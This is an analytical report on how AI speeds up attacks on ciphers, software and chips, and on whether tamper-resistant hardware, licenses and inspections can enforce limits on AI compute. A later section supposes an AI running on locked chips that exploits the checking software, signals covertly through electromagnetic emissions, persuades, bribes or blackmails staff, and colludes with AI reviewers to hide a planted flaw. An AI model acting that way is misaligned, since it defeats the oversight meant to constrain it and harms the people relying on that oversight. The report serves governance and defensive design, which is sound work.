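| All 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the predictions of difficulty are evidently rough. The zero in the elite row matters more for locks, because a good lock is meant to be a hardened target. Irregular also reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On this evidence, the most carefully defended products still resisted attack in the autumn of 2026. But GPT-5.6 Sol also never solved Zero Energy, which the next generation solved in every completed run.

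In a separate set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at evasion 52% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If these tasks resemble evading a real security team, AI may be improving faster at breaking in than at staying unnoticed. That would help owners who rely on detection and response, but not once an attacker has the device in their own workshop.

### What AI does for people without expertise

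The best controlled comparison of novices is a randomized trial by RAND, a research institute. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to chatbots from 2025 and the other half none. On the easiest of three attacks, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with a technical background. Novices who completed an attack were 2.2 times faster with AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. Half of the participants with AI had a chatbot refuse to answer at least once.

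The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and its main result was out of date within months. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers' instructions to the agents contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

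This second study included no novices, so it doesn't measure how many could have installed and run the agents themselves. It does suggest that the earlier trial measured the wrong thing for today's purposes, because a novice's lack of skill matters much less when an agent does the work than when a chatbot only gives advice.

Money can also partly replace skill. AISI found that letting a model process ten times as much text improved its results by up to 59%, without requiring more skill from the person running it. Under the scoring rules for smart cards, an attack would then earn fewer points for expertise but require more spending on computing.

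AI seems to help highly skilled people less. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that in one competition, teams with AI solved 3.2 times as many challenges as teams without it, but only 1.69 times as many among the top 5%. The best human team beat the best team with AI. Stronger or more motivated teams may have been more likely to use AI, which would exaggerate its benefit.

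In a test on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, Zou, Fredrikson and colleagues found that their AI system outperformed nine of ten human professionals. A delay rating that assumes an attacker as skilled as one of those nine could therefore be too long, even if the tenth would still be the most capable attacker.

### Thinner evidence on hardware

The software results carry over to hardware only where the hardware task has already become a digital one. An AI model can read, copy and run software thousands of times, but with hardware, someone may have to open a package, attach instruments or make measurements before the model has anything to analyze.

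Chip reverse engineering is partly such a task. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents small chip designs they had not seen before. Some were layouts, which are drawings of a chip's physical features, and others were netlists, which list its logic gates and the connections between them. The agents had to use what they learned, for example by finding planted defects or writing software to control an undocumented component.

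Across tasks, median run times ranged from 21 minutes to a little over three hours, and pass rates from zero to 80%. On one task, starting from a layout instead of a netlist raised the median time only from 25 to 37 minutes. In a separate demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out an exact description of a small AI accelerator from its layout in under ten minutes. Rearranging a circuit to make it harder to read, without adding a secret key, had no detectable effect, but most conditions had only four to ten valid runs, so the study could have detected only a large effect.

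*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) measured how often AI could turn a netlist back into a compact design that an engineer can read and change. The paper's system succeeded at least once for 17 of 21 combinations of model and design, compared with 6 when a model was simply given the whole netlist. With a cheap model, the median cost was under a dollar. An earlier version of the system recovered the largest design in the study, which had 20,794 gates, in one of two runs.

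Secret keys gave more protection than complexity did. The system could recover a locked circuit, but without the right key it could not confirm what the original circuit did. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol guessed the correct key in 69 of 120 attempts on one set of locks, where a random guess had at most a 1 in 256 chance of being right. An attacker with only the design can't tell which guesses are right, but one who owns a working chip may be able to, so secret keys probably protect a stolen design better than a device on sale.

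Both studies used designs that are tiny by commercial standards. A modern AI processor has tens of billions of transistors, though an attacker may need to understand only the small part that enforces a restriction. The agents also received clean digital files, and getting a comparable file from a finished chip takes laboratory work that neither study timed. Neither study compared the agents with human engineers on the same designs, so the results don't show how much faster AI made the work.

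There is even less evidence on attacks that measure a chip's physical behavior, such as its power use or radio emissions, while it handles a secret, as Roche's attack on the YubiKey did. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), states that AI agents reduce the expertise and cost such attacks require, but its leading example is a framework from 2023. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) describes this use of language models as promising but not yet systematically studied. AI probably does speed up the analysis, since much of it consists of writing and revising programs, but how much it speeds up a whole attack is unknown. Hackers reportedly used an AI coding tool to break the Switch 2, but nobody knows how long they would have needed without it.

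### The ciphers solved in autumn 2026

Historical ciphers show what can happen to protection that depends on a shortage of human effort. In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of them. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, in Digital Journal, 2026) describes this as a turning point in a field that had belonged to scholars and dedicated hobbyists. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP in October that AI had solved most of the list since mid-September.

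According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), GPT-6 Astra deciphered a coded 1809 military briefing to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, in about six hours. Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave the model a single blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. The model both read the handwritten marks and broke the code, which usually requires different specialists.

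The cipher's survival for 217 years is very weak evidence of its strength. For most of that time probably nobody was working on it, and the few people with the right skills had other letters to read. Like the Xbox One, it lasted partly because few people attacked it. Once an attempt took only a few hours of computing and no training, the letter and many others like it lost nearly all of that protection at once.

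Deciphering the letter was also about as easy a case as AI could get. Church needed only a picture of it, and wrong guesses could not destroy it. A correct solution was easy to recognize because it read as sensible French. A random code for a nuclear lock contains no language patterns for a model to analyze, so a limit on wrong tries works as well against AI as against a person.

### What AI shortens and what it may not

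Suppose *C* is the part of an attack that AI can speed up, *a* is how many times faster AI makes it, and *U* is the part that AI leaves alone. If the parts follow one another, the attack takes

T = U + C/a.

Two hypothetical locks each hold for 50 weeks against human attackers. Bypassing lock P takes 45 weeks of study and analysis and 5 weeks in the laboratory. Bypassing lock Q takes 5 weeks of study and analysis and 45 weeks in the laboratory.

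| Speed of analysis | Lock P | Lock Q |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 weeks | 50 weeks |
| 10 times faster | 9.5 weeks | 45.5 weeks |
| 100 times faster | About 5.5 weeks | About 45 weeks |

The two locks would have had the same delay rating before AI, but one has lost most of its delay and the other hardly any. Almost all of the loss comes from the first tenfold improvement. After that, even a much better model saves the attacker little time, and the remaining delay depends on whether *U* really is fixed.

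| Part of an attack | Likely effect of AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a specialism | Much shorter | RAND's challenges; the ciphers |
| Searching for flaws in software | Much shorter, but less so for hardened products | AISI; Irregular |
| Understanding a small circuit | Probably much shorter | Zhou and colleagues; Efe and colleagues |
| Analyzing physical measurements | Probably shorter | Very little measurement |
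| Getting the device | Little change | No direct test |
| Handling it in a laboratory | Little change so far | A biology trial, by analogy |
| Getting scarce instruments | Little change, unless AI finds a cheaper way | No direct test |
| Recovering from a destructive mistake | No change, though mistakes may be rarer | No direct test |

AI agents provide an additional gain on work that can be divided, because an attacker can run many copies at once without hiring and training more people. The cost of computing then limits how much the attacker can shorten the elapsed time, except where one step must wait for another.

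The best trial of hands-on work comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. The core workflow was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%.

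Growing cells is not much like soldering wires to a chip, and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. RAND's result from that period soon became obsolete because agents took over the whole task. An agent can't take over laboratory work without a robot or a willing person, so the laboratory result may last longer, though better coaching could still weaken it.

Some of what looks like *U* can shrink in other ways. AI can't make an Xbox One restart faster, but an attacker with ten consoles could run Gaasedelen's six days of restarts in about 14 hours. Equipment can also get cheaper, as it did for attacks on protected server memory, and AI could speed up the search for simpler designs.

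Irreversible damage is probably the most durable obstacle. The agents in these tests mostly succeeded by trial and error. In the Zero Energy runs they repaired their own tools, and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected a mistake in its reading of the chip layout. A tamper response that disables the device after the first mistake prevents this. AI might still raise the chance of success on a single attempt by helping the attacker prepare. If it raised that chance from 5% to 20%, a thief with one weapon would still fail four times out of five, but with ten weapons the chance of at least one success would rise from about 40% to nearly 90%.

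AI also changes which locks are expensive to attack. It mainly shortens the work of developing an attack, the cost of which is *F*. Much of *c*, the cost of repeating the attack on each device, comes from physical work. We can return to the imaginary locks X and Y and assume that AI cuts *F* by 90% but doesn't change *c*.

| | Lock X | Lock Y |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost before AI | $2 million | $20,000 |
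| Development cost with AI | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost per device, unchanged | $100 | $5,000 |
| Total for one device before AI | $2,000,100 | $25,000 |
| Total for one device with AI | $200,100 | $7,000 |

The two locks now cost the same to defeat at about 40 devices, down from about 400. A design that relies on being hard to figure out loses much more protection than one that requires slow physical work on every unit.

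### Gains for defenders

Designers can use the same AI tools to find flaws before a product goes on sale. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and a modern phone, and Irregular is reporting them to the makers. AISI notes that security teams have reported significant advances in finding flaws by using recent models. Tests such as AISI's and RAND's do not measure these gains, because nobody in them uses AI to strengthen the target.

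*LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes tools that check a design before manufacture. One predicts from the netlist which parts of a circuit will leak secrets through physical signals, a job that normally requires exhaustive simulation. Another searches the design code for hidden malicious logic. The agents in the study by Zhou and colleagues also fixed an average of at least 7.5 of 8 planted defects, in a median time of 21 to 44 minutes depending on the version of the circuit. A designer also has advantages that an attacker lacks, including the full specification, readable code and as many test chips as the budget allows.

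Hardware makers are at a disadvantage, though, because they can check a chip only with the AI models that exist before manufacture, while attackers can wait for better ones. Software makers can also use the newer models and send out fixes, but a flaw in a chip's permanent code stays in every unit already sold, as it did with the Nintendo Switch.

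## Whether delay is enough for hardware that enforces limits on AI

Enforcement hardware would also have to withstand attackers with better AI than its designers had. Proposals differ on whether the hardware must be impossible to defeat or just too expensive to defeat, and American officials had a similar disagreement about nuclear locks.

### What the proposals ask for

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, set the strictest standard. They want graphics chips that refuse to run any program without a machine-checkable proof that it meets agreed safety rules. They assume the attacker is a superintelligent AI or a person using one, and argue that only provably secure hardware could withstand it. If the hardware detected tampering, it would erase its keys and might destroy parts of itself. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply a similar standard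 to AI systems in general. Above some level of risk, developers would have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety.

Dalrymple also had the original idea for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A flexHEG would seal an AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. It could confirm, for example, that a company had used less than a set amount of computing to train a model, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

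Petrie and colleagues want flexHEGs to resist even states. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume in the same series, accepts that flexHEGs don't have to be absolutely secure, as long as most actors would lose more by cheating than they would gain. For companies or states that want to cheat secretly, it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find. A state that openly breaks a treaty no longer cares about leaving evidence, so the device has to disable the chip.

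*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the protection across the chip. Thousands of small circuits would each control an essential function and disable it unless they had recently received a valid license. The design is meant mainly to resist a secret project with a budget of $1 billion and, more ambitiously, a state. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so a few defeated chips would not count as a failure.

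Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sets different standards for private and state attackers. For companies and well-funded private groups, bypassing the hardware should cost more than obeying the rules. Tampering by states should leave evidence that inspectors can find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) has a similarly modest aim. It proposes chips that need periodic authorization and lock themselves if someone tampers with them, but describes changes to their firmware as "not intended to achieve perfect security".

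The US Congress is considering a simpler measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defense bill in November 2026. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them.

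| Proposal | Attacker in view | Response to tampering | Check-ins and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant hardware | Superintelligent AI, or people using it | Device erases its keys and may destroy itself | Networks of devices that help detect intrusions |
| FlexHEGs | Companies and states | Device erases its keys and may disable the chip | Updates or licenses, perhaps every three months; random inspections |
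| Embedded off-switches | Secret $1 billion project; ideally also a state | Circuits stop essential functions without a license | Licenses lasting days, or a month in one variant |
| Tiered tamper evidence | Companies, private groups and states | Tampering leaves evidence | Inspections and a chip registry |
| Chip Security Act | Smugglers | Main aim is to reveal diversion | Audits, company statements or location signals |

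Few of these writers mention the locks on nuclear weapons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites PALs as a precedent for chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it. Ansari compares the same idea to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Both comparisons are about who has to agree, not how long the lock would hold against someone who has the weapon. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat the story that the launch code was eight zeros as an example of poor security. Petrie and Aarne look instead to the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, and note that people have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals. Petrie doesn't mention nuclear locks, although the embedded off-switch is probably the closest of these designs to a modern PAL.

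### A holder with AI help

In the three-barrier example, an alarm after the first barrier left 40 minutes of delay, and the guards needed 25 minutes to arrive. If AI makes the attacker ten times faster, only 4 minutes remain. An earlier alarm wouldn't help, because the whole attack takes 4.5 minutes. The guards would have to arrive in less than 4 minutes, or the remaining barriers would have to be strong enough to delay a human without AI for more than 250 minutes.

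| Attacker's speed | Delay after the alarm | Response time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40 minutes | 25 minutes | Defender wins with 15 minutes to spare |
| Ten times faster at everything | 4 minutes | 25 minutes | Attacker wins by 21 minutes |
| Ten times faster, except for 25 minutes of physical work at the third barrier | 26.5 minutes | 25 minutes | Defender wins with 1.5 minutes to spare |

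The last row is probably the most realistic for a sealed chip, since AI has so far shortened analysis much more than laboratory work.

With chips, the race between bypass and response would last weeks or months. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device could regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that someone would investigate if the signals stopped. Suppose chips report every 30 days, inspectors take 14 days to arrive, and a bypass requires 180 days with the chip disconnected. The inspectors will arrive within 44 days of the disconnection, well before the bypass is finished. If AI shortens the bypass to 18 days, they could arrive 26 days too late. But if the chips report daily, the inspectors will arrive within 15 days, before even the faster bypass is finished.

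The best argument for relying on delay is that the owner can compensate for a faster attacker by responding sooner, which is much cheaper than replacing every chip. This works only if the attack interrupts the signals and the holder lets the inspectors in.

An expiring license doesn't require anyone to enter the building. It also works on chips that are in an unknown place and have no internet connection, so they couldn't receive an instruction to switch off. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the threat of a shutdown to discourage people from diverting chips.

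But a license that runs out doesn't stop the holder from working on a bypass. If the authority stops renewing licenses on day *D*, each license lasts up to *L* days, and the holder completes a bypass on day *B*, the chips are out of use for at least

max(0, B − D − L) days.

With *D* at 14 days and *B* at 180 days, three-month licenses keep the chips idle for at least 76 days and one-week licenses for at least 159. If *B* falls to 18 days, neither license length guarantees any idle time. Licenses therefore pause use of the chips. The stop becomes permanent only if someone recovers the chips during the pause or the tamper response ruins them when the holder tries to finish the bypass.

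Shorter licenses make the pause longer but burden honest operators more, since they could lose the use of their chips if communications failed. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which leaves time to deliver new ones by satellite or even by hand.

### Inspections and private possession

Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a holder has tampered with a fraction *f* of a large stock, and the inspectors recognize tampering whenever they see it, checking *n* chips finds at least one altered chip with probability of about

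1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose inspectors check a random 100 out of 10,000 chips. If the holder has altered 500, the inspectors are 99% likely to find at least one altered chip. If the holder has altered only 10, the chance is about 10%. Sampling therefore works well for rules that take many altered chips to break, such as a limit on training, but poorly when altering one is enough.

The inspections must also be hard to predict. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" audits, which might let holders move evidence before the auditors arrive. The audits are also only one of several options the Commerce Department could choose. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism seems right, and regulators could address it by making the visits random.

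A state can also refuse to let inspectors in. It would then have the chips in private for as long as it liked, which is the situation where delay failed for a stolen nuclear weapon. No police force could intervene, and Petrie and Aarne imagine such a state assigning thousands of experts to look for flaws.

One reply is that other states can respond in other ways, such as restarting their own AI programs, so the state that cheated gains only a head start. Petrie and colleagues describe a simple model in which an agreement is stable if other states detect cheating soon enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning an AI race at or below 75%. They also assume that an uncoordinated race has at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that winning is at most about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement.

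These numbers roughly fit a calculation in which keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Cheating is then worth

0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.

If slower detection raised the chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2, and the agreement would no longer hold. On this view, a lock only has to last long enough for rivals to notice and catch up. The reply is persuasive if the states are evenly matched, but a delay offers little protection if one state is so far ahead that nobody could catch up in that time.

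Chips to practice on are easier to get than practice copies of nuclear weapons were, because a large data center has thousands of identical chips. AI chips also break often. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 chips that had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta traced most of the unexpected ones to hardware. A holder could report a few chips as lost or broken and send them to a laboratory. Regulators could keep a registry and require holders to return every failed chip. That would limit the supply, but it probably wouldn't catch someone who needed only five chips.

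### The price of unlocking a chip

Suppose a bypass costs $5 million to develop and $2,000 to apply to each chip. For a holder with 10,000 chips, the cost per chip is

$5,000,000 / 10,000 + $2,000 = $2,500.

Leading AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. At an assumed price of $30,000, the bypass adds about 8% to the cost of each chip, which would hardly deter anyone who badly wanted to use them. A holder with only 100 chips would pay $52,000 per chip for the bypass, more than the chip costs. The bypass cost per chip falls below the price of a chip at about 180 chips.

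If AI cut the development cost by 90%, the average cost of bypassing 10,000 chips would fall only from $2,500 to $2,050 per chip. AI would lower the cost more by finding a method that needed only software. If that method cost $10 per chip instead of $2,000, the average would drop to $510 even at the original development cost. Such a method would be a class break like the one that ended Nvidia's mining limit.

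A tamper response adds the cost of the chips it ruins. Let *P* be the price of a chip and *p* the chance that a bypass works without destroying it. If the holder buys replacements until *N* chips work, the extra cost for each working chip is

F/N + (P + c)/p − P.

| Chance that a chip survives the bypass | Extra cost per working chip |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2,500 |
| 90% | About $6,100 |
| 50% | $34,500 |
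| 5% | $610,500 |

A tamper response that ruins only half of the chips raises the cost of a bypass above the price of a second chip, so it would discourage a buyer far more than doubling or tripling the labor would.

However, this calculation assumes that the holder loses something of value when a chip is ruined. If the authority has already stopped renewing the licenses, the chips are nearly worthless to the holder, who loses little by risking them. With a 50% survival rate, a holder with 10,000 idle chips could get 5,000 working ones for $25 million, or $5,000 each. Switching off the chips therefore removes much of the tamper response's deterrent effect, although the response still halves the number of chips the holder can use.

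False alarms are more tolerable in AI chips than in nuclear weapons. If one chip in 1,000 destroyed itself by mistake each year, an owner of 10,000 chips would lose 10 a year, worth about $300,000. A cooling failure that set off thousands at once would be much worse. Tegmark and Omohundro also warn that an attacker could trigger the response on purpose to disable hardware.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for *c*. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate the cost per device. Those enclosures protect small security processors, whereas an enclosure for an AI chip may have to let out 1,200 watts of heat. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the FIPS 140-3 standard was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind, and cites estimates that protection against them would take 18 months to four years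 to develop.

Ansari argues that physical attacks by states would not scale, because altering thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible. The embedded off-switch is designed to make this true. An attacker would have to disable most of a chip's security circuits without damaging the functions they control. If each alteration succeeds with probability *r*, and the attacker needs *n* of them, the chip survives with probability

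rⁿ.

If each of 5,000 alterations has a 99.9% chance of success, fewer than 1% of chips survive. If better tools raise the chance to 99.99%, about 61% survive. The protection is very strong until tools reach a certain precision and then weakens quickly, so a designer would need to know how precise an attacker's tools could become during the life of the chip.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to defeat the circuits one at a time, but a flaw in their shared design could let the attacker defeat them all at once. To prevent such a class break, Petrie proposes putting several different designs in each chip. Ansari doubts that the proposed circuits, at about 40,000 transistors each, have enough room for the usual defenses against someone who measures or disturbs their operation. There may be room to make them larger, since 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5% of a large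 AI chip.

One of Petrie's variants even has an estimated delay time. It uses no cryptography. Each circuit stores a secret of 10,000 bits, and every license has to contain 50 of them. Each license reveals some of the secret, so guessing the next one becomes easier over time. At one guess a second, if an observer has already seen a fraction *f* of the secret, guessing the unseen bits takes about

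2^(50 × (1 − f)) seconds.

Picking would take about 36 million years for a new chip, 6,000 years once a quarter of the secret has been revealed, and just over one year once half has been revealed. Petrie expects half to be revealed after five years of monthly licenses. Only the one-year figure is in the paper, and it does not measure resistance to a bypass.

### An AI system on the hardware it would defeat

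An AI system running on locked chips would be a very different attacker, because it has no workshop and the people who run the data center may want the lock to hold. A sealed enclosure therefore adds little protection against it unless it has human accomplices. It would more likely look for flaws in the software that checks the rules, or for forbidden work that the software would classify as permitted. Petrie and Aarne list both attacks, along with theft of the keys that authorize the devices, though the attackers they discuss are people.

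*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) treats the model itself as a possible threat. It raises the possibility that an advanced model could send secret messages by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its hardware. For the most sensitive systems, the standard requires shielded racks that reduce the power of such signals by a factor of ten billion.

People are another weak point. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that advanced AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them, and warn against giving a small group too much power. Requiring several independent parties to sign each license would help, since the AI would have to manipulate or coerce all of them. The comparison with PALs fits this case better than that of a holder with a laboratory.

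Defenders have a great advantage over this attacker because they can cut the power as soon as they know what is happening, but the attack could be over in hours. In the UK institute's tests, the fastest break-in to its hardest simulated network took just over five hours, so a week-long license would probably expire too late. Petrie's design counts computing operations instead of days, so an authority could issue much smaller allowances. A data center that needed approval every hour would be more secure, but it would stop working whenever the approval system failed.

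The AI might also have helped build the device that limits it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write the software that verifies claims about computing, while other AI systems spend at least as much effort looking for faults in it. If the reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the software, or had similar aims, they might miss a deliberate flaw or choose not to report it. This is a good reason to ask for a mathematical proof, which a simple program can check without anyone having to trust the proof's author.

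### When the response comes too late

The original inequality assumed that the loss occurs as soon as the attacker gets through. That is true of a nuclear detonation, but some of the uses of AI that these proposals would prevent take time. If the harm takes a further time *H* after a bypass, and detecting and stopping the attack take *D* and *R*, the defender wins when

B + H > D + R.

In the example where AI shortened the bypass to 18 days, inspectors relying on monthly reports arrive up to 44 days after the bypass begins. Petrie and Aarne note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 chips. If the holder wants to do a similar training run, the harm is complete 74 days after the bypass begins. The inspectors would therefore arrive at least 30 days before the run finishes, even if the lock had failed up to 26 days earlier.

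Adapting an existing model is much faster. Ansari reports that it typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, or about half a day on the same chips. The holder would finish on day 19, and the inspectors could be more than three weeks late. If the goal is to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), *H* may be only minutes. The holder can then send copies elsewhere, and disabling the original chips won't affect those copies.

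Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting the weights so that they can run only on approved devices. Stolen files would then be useless without a key, and the thief would have to break an enclosure to get one. But a single successful attack would be enough to expose the weights, and nobody could reverse it. The hardware would therefore have to resist attack for as long as the model was worth stealing. A delay of months could be adequate for enforcing a limit on large training runs but far too short for keeping weights secret.

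### What a proof can replace

Tegmark and Omohundro would replace delay with proof. They argue that an AI cannot do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. They also argue that because a computer has a finite number of states, if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it that a sufficiently capable AI may find.

This reasoning is sound for a fully specified machine. But a proof about a chip has the form "if the chip behaves as described, it will follow the rule". An attacker who cuts a wire or disturbs the voltage makes the first part false, and the proof no longer applies. If the proof itself is correct, then

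P(rule broken) ≤ P(some assumption fails).

Suppose the designers prove that a chip's logic never runs without a license, but a skilled attacker has a 5% chance of altering that logic without triggering the tamper response. The risk of a bypass could still be 5%, because the proof rules out only mistakes in the logic. The enclosure has to protect against all other risks.

Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection among the unsolved problems. They would like a proof that a device's sensors would detect every physically possible attack. Such a proof would solve the problem, but it would require an accurate mathematical description of the enclosure, the sensors and anything an attacker might do to them.

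In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could gather accurate enough data about the starting conditions. For a chip, those conditions would include small manufacturing differences between units. Omohundro replied that most of the post's specific points were right, but that more powerful adversaries and AI that is better at mathematics would change the conclusion.

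Better AI makes proofs easier to produce but doesn't ensure that their assumptions are true. Omohundro's reply therefore seems stronger for software than for enclosures. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, makes a similar distinction. The speaker favors using AI to write formally verified software, but considers proofs about the effects of AI on biology far beyond current science. A sealed box is much simpler than a living cell, so a useful proof about a few well-understood attacks may be possible, but a proof that covers every attack seems very unlikely.

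Even so, proving the logic correct would be valuable, because logic flaws are the easiest for AI to find and the cheapest to exploit on thousands of chips. A proof could rule out many of these class breaks, leaving attackers to do slow physical work on each chip. Petrie and Aarne report that the security software on the small control processors inside Nvidia's chips appears to be formally verified already.

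A proof also can't show that the factory built what the designers drew. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by inserting a backdoor during design or manufacture than by attacking finished chips, because a backdoor could affect a whole production run. Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a random sample of chips to look for changes. This destroys the sampled chips, so no chip that goes into service has been checked this way.
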